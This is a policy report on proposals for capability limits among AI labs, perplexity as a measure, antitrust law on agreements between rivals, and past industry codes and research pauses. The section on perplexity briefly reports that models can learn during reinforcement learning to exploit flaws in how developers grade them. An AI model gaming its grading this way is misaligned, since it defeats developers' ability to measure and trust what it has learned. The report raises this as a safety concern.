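On the day Burnham spoke, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a lab could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fauchet writes in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that developers would wait at each limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

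Anthropic acted alone. Also on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

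The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At that rate, a lab would have to delay a training run by two or three weeks to postpone those capabilities by one day. The estimate depends on the group's model, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other labs can carry on as before. A joint delay would do more, since it would also slow the other labs.

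### Perplexity as a yardstick

A joint limit needs a measure that every lab can apply, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next were p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so labs would limit capability by agreeing on a minimum perplexity.

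Calculating perplexity takes little computing power. Perplexity usually improves smoothly as developers use more computing power for pretraining, so a lab can predict roughly when it will reach a limit. The test also can't become useless because models get full marks, as many benchmarks have. However, labs would need to use the same test passages, keep them out of their training data, and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

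Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer's software rewards success. This training can make a model much better at programming or using tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way and still comply. Relying more on reinforcement learning would also be bad for safety, since models can learn during it to exploit flaws in how their developers grade them.

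Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure. It might still work as one of several, for example alongside tests of how well a model does AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but the labs would have more to argue about.

### American law on agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only if there is an agreement, so Anthropic can delay a training run for any reason, and if OpenAI sees this and independently decides to slow down too, neither has broken the law.

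Even inviting a rival to coordinate can lead to an antitrust case. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to suggest that Valassis and its only major rival end their price war. A similar case against OpenAI seems unlikely, because its proposal is about safety and American companies have wide freedom to argue for public policies. But private talks between labs about when each will train or release its next model would be much riskier.

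Courts treat the most harmful agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. It is unclear which approach a court would take to an agreement between labs to limit AI capabilities. The agreement would restrict competition on quality, because the labs would be agreeing not to offer a better product. But unlike an ordinary production quota, it would still let them sell as much AI as customers wanted.

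A safety purpose is a weak defence in either case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that banned members from competing on price for projects. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed buildings and bridges and endanger the public. Without deciding whether that was true, the court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

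This is awkward for the labs because the main argument for a joint limit is that competition makes AI dangerous. They would do better arguing that the limit helps competition, for example because customers will buy more AI if they trust it. They could also argue that the restriction is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. That argument might justify a short wait while two labs test each other's models, but probably not an open-ended limit on everything they train.

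Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven kinds, including joint safety tests, shared incident reports, shared computing power for safety work, and an agreement to pause development at a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried joint testing, on each other's models in 2025. Most of the seven leave each lab free to build what it wants, except the pause, which most resembles OpenAI's proposal.

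Company lawyers have good reason to be careful, because the Justice Department can bring criminal charges over the clearest cartels, and customers who win a private lawsuit get three times their losses. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of such a case may discourage labs from working together on safety. That is plausible, although labs may also use competition law as an excuse to avoid commitments they don't want to make.

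### European law

EU law has more room for a safety argument. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on how it functions prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and explicitly includes those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A capability limit among leading labs fits that description well. However, an agreement is still legal if it meets four conditions:

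- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction is indispensable to achieving it;
- the companies do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement that met these conditions. Manufacturers and importers with more than 95% of European washing machine sales had agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. The agreement reduced choice and was likely to raise some prices, but buyers would save on electricity, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. The companies also continued to compete on price, brand and technology.

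The Commission took the opposite view of an agreement among BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group. The German carmakers had developed systems for cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel purely for restricting technical development. The comparison with AI labs is not exact, because the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, while the labs would hold back one they consider dangerous. But the case shows that companies can break European competition law without discussing prices.

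A capability limit would have the most difficulty meeting the second and third conditions. The benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to everyone, including people who never buy AI. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between rivals accept benefits of this kind in sustainability agreements if the product's customers are a large part of the group that benefits. Companies could easily show this for a disaster that threatened everyone, but they would find it much harder to show how likely the disaster was and how far the limit reduced the risk.

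To show that the limit was indispensable, the labs would have to explain why each could not act alone. Anthropic's experience is some evidence for this, since it made a unilateral promise and dropped it partly because of competition. The labs would also have to defend the measure used to set the limit. If Kaplan is right that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, a limit based on it would restrict competition without reliably reducing the danger.

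### What advance guidance could do

Labs can ask regulators whether a plan is legal instead of waiting for a court to decide. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation they allow. The situation became less clear later that year, when the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

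Companies can still describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it currently intends to challenge it. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American agencies promised to answer urgent requests about public health within seven days. A few days later, the Justice Department cleared five distributors' plan to work together to supply masks and other medical equipment. A similar letter could specify, for example, that AI labs may share information about dangerous incidents and run joint tests, but may not discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

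Such a letter doesn't bind the courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its position if the facts change. It also can't make an illegal agreement legal. For firmer protection, the labs would need Congress to pass a law. Under a 1984 law, research joint ventures that notify the government face only single damages instead of triple. However, that law generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, so a joint pause would probably need a new law. Felstead suggests using existing laws on research and information sharing as models.

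European and British authorities have gone further on environmental agreements. The European Commission can write guidance letters on new questions. Britain's CMA promised in 2023 not to fine companies that discuss an environmental agreement with it openly, if they address any concerns it raises. For agreements to fight climate change, the CMA also counts benefits to everyone in Britain, including people who don't buy the product. It could do the same for agreements to reduce catastrophic AI risks, which also affect people who aren't customers.

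Rivals can also legally ask a government to impose a limit on all of them. In the United States, this is generally lawful even if the companies hope to hurt a competitor. Fauchet, an engineering professor, wants the leading labs to reach a strong agreement first and then take it to governments. Going to governments first is legally safer, because companies that obey a mandatory limit don't need an agreement with each other.

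### If three labs capped capability

In a hypothetical market, three leading labs have 25% of sales each, and five smaller developers have 5% each. The HHI is 2,000, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The three leaders agree not to train anything more capable than their current models until they can show better safeguards. The smaller developers are about a year behind.

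In the first version of the story, the smaller developers catch up. A year later all eight sell models of similar quality, and customers have less reason to pay extra for the leaders' models. Each smaller developer's share rises to 9%, and each leader's falls to about 18%. Prices for the best models would probably also fall.

In the second version, governments, cloud companies or large customers require every developer to prove it meets the leaders' safety standard. The tests, security and outside evaluators cost each developer $1 billion a year. If total sales are $100 billion, this is 4% of each leader's revenue but 20% of each smaller developer's. If each had a 15% profit margin before the new cost, the smaller developers now lose money while the leaders remain profitable. Four of the smaller developers close, and the leaders divide up their customers.

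| | Before the cap | Smaller developers catch up | Four of them close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leader's share | 25% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| Smaller developers | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of each smaller developer | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| HHI | 2,000 | About 1,410 | About 3,030 |

The same cap can make the market more or less concentrated, depending on which companies must meet the accompanying standard. Concentration falls if only the three leaders must meet it, but rises if every company must and compliance costs a small company about as much as a large one.

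Even the first version makes customers wait longer for better models, including hospitals and laboratories that could use them to save lives. The leaders also save the billions they would have spent on the next training run, which is a typical benefit of a cartel. If the danger is real, the limit may be justified, but a competition authority would still count these effects against it.

A smaller developer may also continue past the cap. It would then have the best model in the world, and the three leaders would have to choose between abandoning the agreement and losing customers. This could easily happen if three American labs agreed on a cap, because it would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Fauchet warns that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". Such an agreement is therefore most stable when outsiders can't catch up, which is also when it is worst for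 competition.

### Do safety pledges protect incumbents?

Some critics think the aim is to protect the market leaders. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded the AI laboratory Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were promoting fears of human extinction to bring about regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Critics could also point to Altman's suggestion to the US Senate that May that the government should license the most powerful models. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day.

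Companies have used safety standards against rivals. In the early 1980s, a private American association was about to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in its widely used safety code. Steel tubing manufacturers objected that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, and they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. They won by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found that they had illegally restrained trade, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The fumes may have been a genuine concern, but people with a financial interest in the outcome decided the vote.

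The costs of complying with rules can also unintentionally increase market concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines over 27,000 websites when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of this effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Because the study concerns a binding law in a different industry, its findings are only suggestive for AI pledges.

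Defenders of the labs can point out that many people who worry about catastrophic risk have no market share to protect. According to Thesis9, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies can no longer act as if the decisions were theirs alone. The labs' conduct does not fit the accusation very well either. OpenAI publicly opposed California's first safety bill in 2024, although the bill would have applied only to very expensive models. Altman told senators in 2023 that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers.

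A capability limit is also a strange way to protect a lead, because it first restricts the companies closest to the limit while their competitors can keep improving. A leader that cared only about its market position would usually prefer to train the next model as soon as possible. This reply is convincing for a limit that binds only the leaders, like the first version of the hypothetical, but much less so once every company has to pay to meet the leaders' safety standard, or once the leaders decide whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough.

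So the accusation is a fairly weak explanation of why labs make these proposals, but it points to a real risk in how they might carry them out. The labs could reduce that risk by letting an independent body set the limit and judge the safeguards, exempting developers whose models are well below the limit, and giving the agreement an end date. California already exempts frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its strictest requirements. OpenAI's proposal would be easier to defend with similar terms, especially if a competitor could appeal to someone other than OpenAI.

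## Industry codes for chemical plants and online hate speech

Other industries made joint promises long before AI companies did, so researchers have had more time to measure the results. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989 and at first judged their own progress. Social media companies signed a European code on illegal hate speech in 2016, and outside organisations started testing their compliance within months.

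Studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, found that members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly, although one study found far fewer accidents. Under the hate speech code, the share of reported posts that companies removed rose from 28% to 70% in about a year, but it is unclear how much the code contributed. The evidence about effects is better for the chemical code, even though it began without outside checks, because American law already required both members and non-members to report their pollution, which let researchers compare them.

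### How Responsible Care worked

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

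Members had to adopt over 100 management practices on pollution, worker safety, emergencies and other matters. The practices specified actions but not results. For example, members promised "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody checked the assessments. Nobody checks the reports that AI companies send to the OECD either. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

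### Free-riding on a shared reputation

When the public judges an industry as a whole, each company's reputation depends partly on what its competitors do. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare this shared reputation to a fishery, which a few careless boats can ruin for everyone. They found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less after the industry adopted Responsible Care.

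A shared reputation also tempts companies to free-ride, or enjoy the benefit while others bear the cost. In a hypothetical industry of 100 equal companies, each can spend $1 million on cleaner equipment. Each company that does so adds $5 million to the value of the industry's reputation, which all 100 share equally. If everyone spends, each company gains $5 million, or $4 million after its own spending. A company that spends nothing while the other 99 spend gains $4.95 million. Every company therefore has a reason not to spend, but if none of them spends, none gains anything. A very large company such as DuPont has less reason to free-ride, because so much of the damage from a bad reputation falls on it.

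King and Lenox argue that a code without outside checks can make free-riding easier by creating a "smoke screen", because good and bad companies have the same label. After an accident, a careless member can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A heavy polluter may therefore have the most to gain from joining.

In 1990, members polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same branches of the industry. AI companies showed the opposite pattern, since those already keeping a promise were the most likely to make it. However, most members had belonged to the association before it adopted the code, so they can't have joined to hide their pollution behind it. Companies that joined later also polluted somewhat more than average, but so did those that left.

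### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register in which American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of methanol. Large plants also usually pollute more than small ones, so they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release each year and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members' and non-members' scores improved, after allowing for each company's size, public profile, focus on chemicals and existing pollution.

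From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in yearly improvement. King and Lenox also compared each company only with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between companies. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant. This comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left, so it was unlikely to detect an effect in either direction.

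The same study's before-and-after comparison, a form of difference-in-differences, is more informative. Before 1990, members and non-members were reducing their toxicity-weighted pollution at similar rates. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. The gap remained significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time.

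The comparison has two weaknesses. The data include only three years before the code. Non-members may also have improved partly because of the code, which King and Lenox suggest drew activists' and regulators' attention to companies outside it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

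Members may also have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture, such as having older equipment that was harder to clean up. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of a study Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013, uses instrumental variables to account for this. These are factors that make a company more or less likely to join but do not otherwise affect the pollution being measured.

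Their example is Dow Chemical, which owns many plants. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, because it has already done some of the work. Dow is then more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so if pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana changes with the pressure on their owners' other plants, membership is the likely reason. This method does not work for companies with only one plant, so for the full sample Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used how common membership was in each branch of the industry and whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

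The published version covers 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 companies, from 1988 to 2001. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, and its pollution intensity, which adjusts for output, by 15.1%, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the code. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

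The finding that the code did not reduce pollution is more reliable than the estimate that it raised pollution by 15.9%. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect, with a likely range from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. The method also depends on companies not carrying improvements from one plant to another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana, the instrument would be invalid. An increase is still possible, because regulators may inspect members less closely, or companies may treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up.

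### Accidents

The best evidence for the code concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again using instrumental variables. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

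The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also estimate a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code. This is nearly twice their estimate for all accidents, which suggests that neither figure is precise.

The code can be expected to work better against accidents than against pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, so managers already want to prevent one and can use advice from other members, whereas cutting routine emissions mostly benefits other people. If members had fewer accidents, they may have partly deserved the better shared reputation that Barnett and King found.

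### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would check every member. The system started in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme.

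Auditors visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. They checked that the company had a system for setting and working towards environmental and safety goals. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a plant could pass while polluting more than its neighbours.

The audits had no detectable effect on pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other chemical plants, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The paper's 2013 draft, which used a different sample, found signs that members' emissions fell faster in 2009 and 2010. That could be a delayed benefit, but a deep recession had just hit manufacturing, and members may have cut production more than others.

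In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) examined 1,136 plants over the same period and found that certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents either. This does not contradict the earlier finding on accidents, because they measured the additional effect of certification, not the effect the code already had.

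By 2002, a voluntary code also had less left to change. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, so auditors were largely checking things companies already had to do.

Certification may work better in other programmes. In their draft, Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies that found plants certified under ISO 14001, a general standard for environmental management, reduced their pollution more than other plants. The Responsible Care audits followed a similar model, so their design alone probably doesn't explain the different results. Selection may explain the difference, since plants chose to seek ISO certification, while Responsible Care members had to accept audits to stay in their trade association.

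### How the EU monitored hate speech

On 31 May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), the companies' main commitments were to prohibit incitement to violence and hatred in their own rules and to have a clear process for reviewing reports of it. They also promised to review most valid reports within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary, but not to remove any particular share of posts. Instagram joined in 2018 and TikTok in 2020, according to the Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*.

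Monitoring took place in rounds of about six weeks. For example, an anti-racism group in Poland might report a Facebook post calling for violence against Roma that it judged illegal under Polish law, then record how quickly Facebook responded and whether it removed the post. In the seventh round, 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634 reports, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). They sent about three-quarters through the channels open to every user and the rest through channels for "trusted flaggers", organisations that the platforms recognise as reliable.

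The table gives the percentage of reported posts that companies removed, and the percentage of reports that they reviewed within 24 hours.

| Monitoring period | All removed | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Reviewed in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 48.5 | 19.1 | 40 |
| Spring 2017 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 37.4 | 51 |
| Late 2017 | 70 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 45.7 | 82 |
| Late 2018 | 72 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 43.5 | 89 |
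| Late 2019 | 71 | 87.6 | 79.7 | 35.9 | 90.4 |
| Spring 2021 | 62.5 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 49.8 | 81 |
| Spring 2022 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 90.4 | 45.4 | 64.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement in removals came in the first year. After 2019, removals fell and reviews became much slower. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) called this a "slowdown in progress", which understates the decline, since the share of reports reviewed within a day had dropped by 26 percentage points in two rounds. All the large platforms still complied with the code because they had promised only to review a majority of reports within a day.

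### What the removal rates measure

Companies knew the Commission was organising these tests and would publish their scores, so they had a reason to treat the monitors' reports with special care. They did treat some reporters better than others. In 2022 the removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for content reported by trusted flaggers than for content reported by ordinary users, up from 13.5 points a year earlier.

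Other tests gave very different results. In early 2017 jugendschutz.net, a German youth protection organisation, reported criminal posts as an ordinary user. Facebook removed 39% of them, Twitter 1% and YouTube 90%. In another check in October 2022, only 12% of 177 antisemitic posts on four platforms had disappeared after about five days. Results can vary with the posts tested, and YouTube did better in the German test than in the official one. Still, these figures make it doubtful that the official rates describe what happens to a typical report.

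The share of reports sent by trusted flaggers also fell, from 45% in the first round to 24% in the seventh, according to the European Commission. If the seventh round had had the same share as the first, the overall removal rate would have been about 69% instead of 64%, so the improvement since 2016 may be slightly larger than it looks. A company's removal rate can also change a great deal in a year. Between 2021 and 2022, YouTube's rose from 59% to 90%, and TikTok's fell from 80% to 60%.

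A score of 100% would not necessarily be ideal. Facebook disagreed with the monitors about 15.5% of the posts they reported in 2022. If Facebook was right about all of these and left them up, it removed about 82% of the other reported posts. Because the monitors reported only posts they considered illegal, a company that also deleted thousands of lawful posts would get the same score as a more careful one. The figures therefore do not measure the risks to free expression that Bukovská (2019), of the campaign group ARTICLE 19, examined in *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*.

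### Why removals rose

The Commission's figures cannot isolate the effect of the code. The first round began several months after the companies signed, so nobody knows how many posts they were removing beforehand. The Commission also had no comparison group, because it did not test platforms outside the code.

Besides the code, companies faced strong pressure from the threat of legislation. In December 2016, after the poor first results, the EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, warned companies that she might propose a law if they did not improve. In March 2017 the German justice minister, Heiko Maas, cited the jugendschutz.net results when he proposed a German law with fines of up to €50 million. Parliament passed it in June, and it applied fully from January 2018. Removals rose most between late 2016 and late 2017, the same period in which the EU threatened legislation and Germany passed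 it.

The German law can't be the whole explanation, because it applied only in Germany and removal rates rose elsewhere too. Most countries had rates below 15% in the first round, and none was below 17% in the second. But companies may have hired moderators and tightened their rules for all of Europe because of the German law, and Jourová's threat covered every EU country. The code and the threats probably worked together. Monitoring gave officials figures they could use to press the companies, and the companies could hope that better scores would make a law unnecessary.

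That would also fit the later decline, because good scores could no longer do much to prevent regulation after the Commission proposed a binding law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2020. The COVID-19 pandemic is another possible cause. It disrupted content moderation in 2020, but it does not easily explain why reviews became even slower in 2022.

### Twitter and the Digital Services Act

Twitter had the lowest removal rate of the large platforms in every round. Its rate rose in the first year, then fell to 36% by late 2019, when the European Commission called it "not in target". The share of reports it reviewed within 24 hours fell from 77% in that round to 54% in spring 2022.

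Twitter was therefore already performing poorly when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and quickly cut about half of its staff. Daniel Hickey of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues found that the weekly rate of English-language hate speech on the platform was about 50% higher in the months after the purchase than before it. They measured what users posted, not how the company handled reports. In May 2023 Twitter left a separate EU code on disinformation, which it could do without penalty. It stayed in the hate speech code, but the Commission's page on that code lists no monitoring round after spring 2022, so there are no comparable figures for the company under Musk.

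By then the Digital Services Act was replacing voluntary promises with legal duties. Platforms must act on reports of illegal content and explain their decisions. Those that reach more than a tenth of the EU's population must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, or face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised hate speech code under the Act. Twitter, now called X, signed it along with Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and others. Signatories promised to review at least two-thirds of the monitors' reports within 24 hours, up from more than half under the earlier code. Of the five large platforms the Commission scored in 2022, only TikTok and YouTube would have met the new standard.

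Signing is still voluntary, and breaking the code is not an offence in itself. But the largest platforms must pay for yearly independent audits, which cover the codes they have signed. The Commission can also treat compliance as evidence that a platform is reducing its risks, so a platform that ignores the code weakens its defence in an investigation. AI companies can similarly use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

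The Commission has been investigating X since December 2023, partly over illegal content. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches of the Act, including misleading verification badges and poor access to data for researchers. The part of the case about illegal content remained open.

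## Genetics: the Asilomar research pause and the Bermuda rule on open data

In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause certain genetic experiments, and as far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause. In 1996 the publicly and charitably funded laboratories sequencing the human genome agreed to publish their data within about a day. Both commitments changed what researchers did, and it is hard to show the same for most AI pledges. But funders soon made both commitments conditions for grants, and genetic engineering was not yet a business when the pause began.

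### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the bacteria could escape and colonise people. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written with AI in mind, Berg was annoyed but consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment.

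By 1973 new methods had made joining DNA easy enough for many more laboratories to do. Berg then chaired a committee for the US National Academy of Sciences, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science*, a comparison with later debates about gene editing, describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write safety guidelines.

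About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. The organisers doubted that the group would agree on anything. On the last evening, a law professor frightened many participants by explaining the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions might face if their experiments harmed someone. The next day, the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume most of the research with precautions and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments.

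Under the recommendations, experiments with a higher estimated risk required better physical barriers and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. An NIH committee adopted the recommendations as interim rules within about a day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in producing guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

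### Why scientists obeyed the pause

Cook-Deegan knew of no violations of the voluntary pause when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for an American bioethics commission. Grace also concludes that everyone complied, even though many scientists disagreed with the request. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone could have broken the pause secretly. But scientists gain little from an experiment they can't publish, and publishing it would have exposed them.

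The pause also seems to have changed what scientists did, because some who wanted to do the experiments waited. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. He later recalled being depressed about Asilomar because he could not see when his laboratory could start its experiments. By contrast, several AI companies got credit under the White House commitments for things they were already doing.

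Funding rules can't explain this compliance, since the NIH had not yet made safety a condition of its grants. Scientists could guess that it might, because the NIH's director promised prompt action on the day Berg announced the pause. They also had good reason to wait because the field was small, its most respected members had signed the letter, and the signers had kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it. Scientists would reconsider the pause at a meeting only about seven months later, and rivals were waiting too, so a laboratory that complied did not expect to fall far behind.

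The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which used recombinant DNA techniques. The Soviet military had more to gain from breaking this binding promise than the scientists had from breaking their voluntary one, which they kept. It could also keep its results secret and faced no inspections under the treaty. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that compliance depends heavily on how tempting it is to cheat.

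### Compliance with the NIH guidelines

Once the NIH had guidelines, it could withdraw funding from institutions that broke them. The guidelines were not regulations, so this power came from contract. Cook-Deegan describes two known violations and one false alarm.

In January 1977 an NIH committee approved a new vector, a piece of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria, but laboratories could not use it until the NIH's director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, apparently did not understand the difference between approval and certification, and used the vector to copy the rat insulin gene. He learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after confirming that the experiment had worked. His group repeated it with a certified vector and announced its success in May without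 mentioning the breach.

A journalist at *Science* revealed the violation in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast, because a Harvard team was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. The NIH took no further action. The vector turned out to be safe, but the group still knew that its method worked, even after destroying the bacteria.

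The other violation had harsher consequences. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He deliberately broke the guidelines and, more seriously, the rules on human experiments. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years, he had to attach the report on his misconduct to certain research proposals and to any request for NIH funding.

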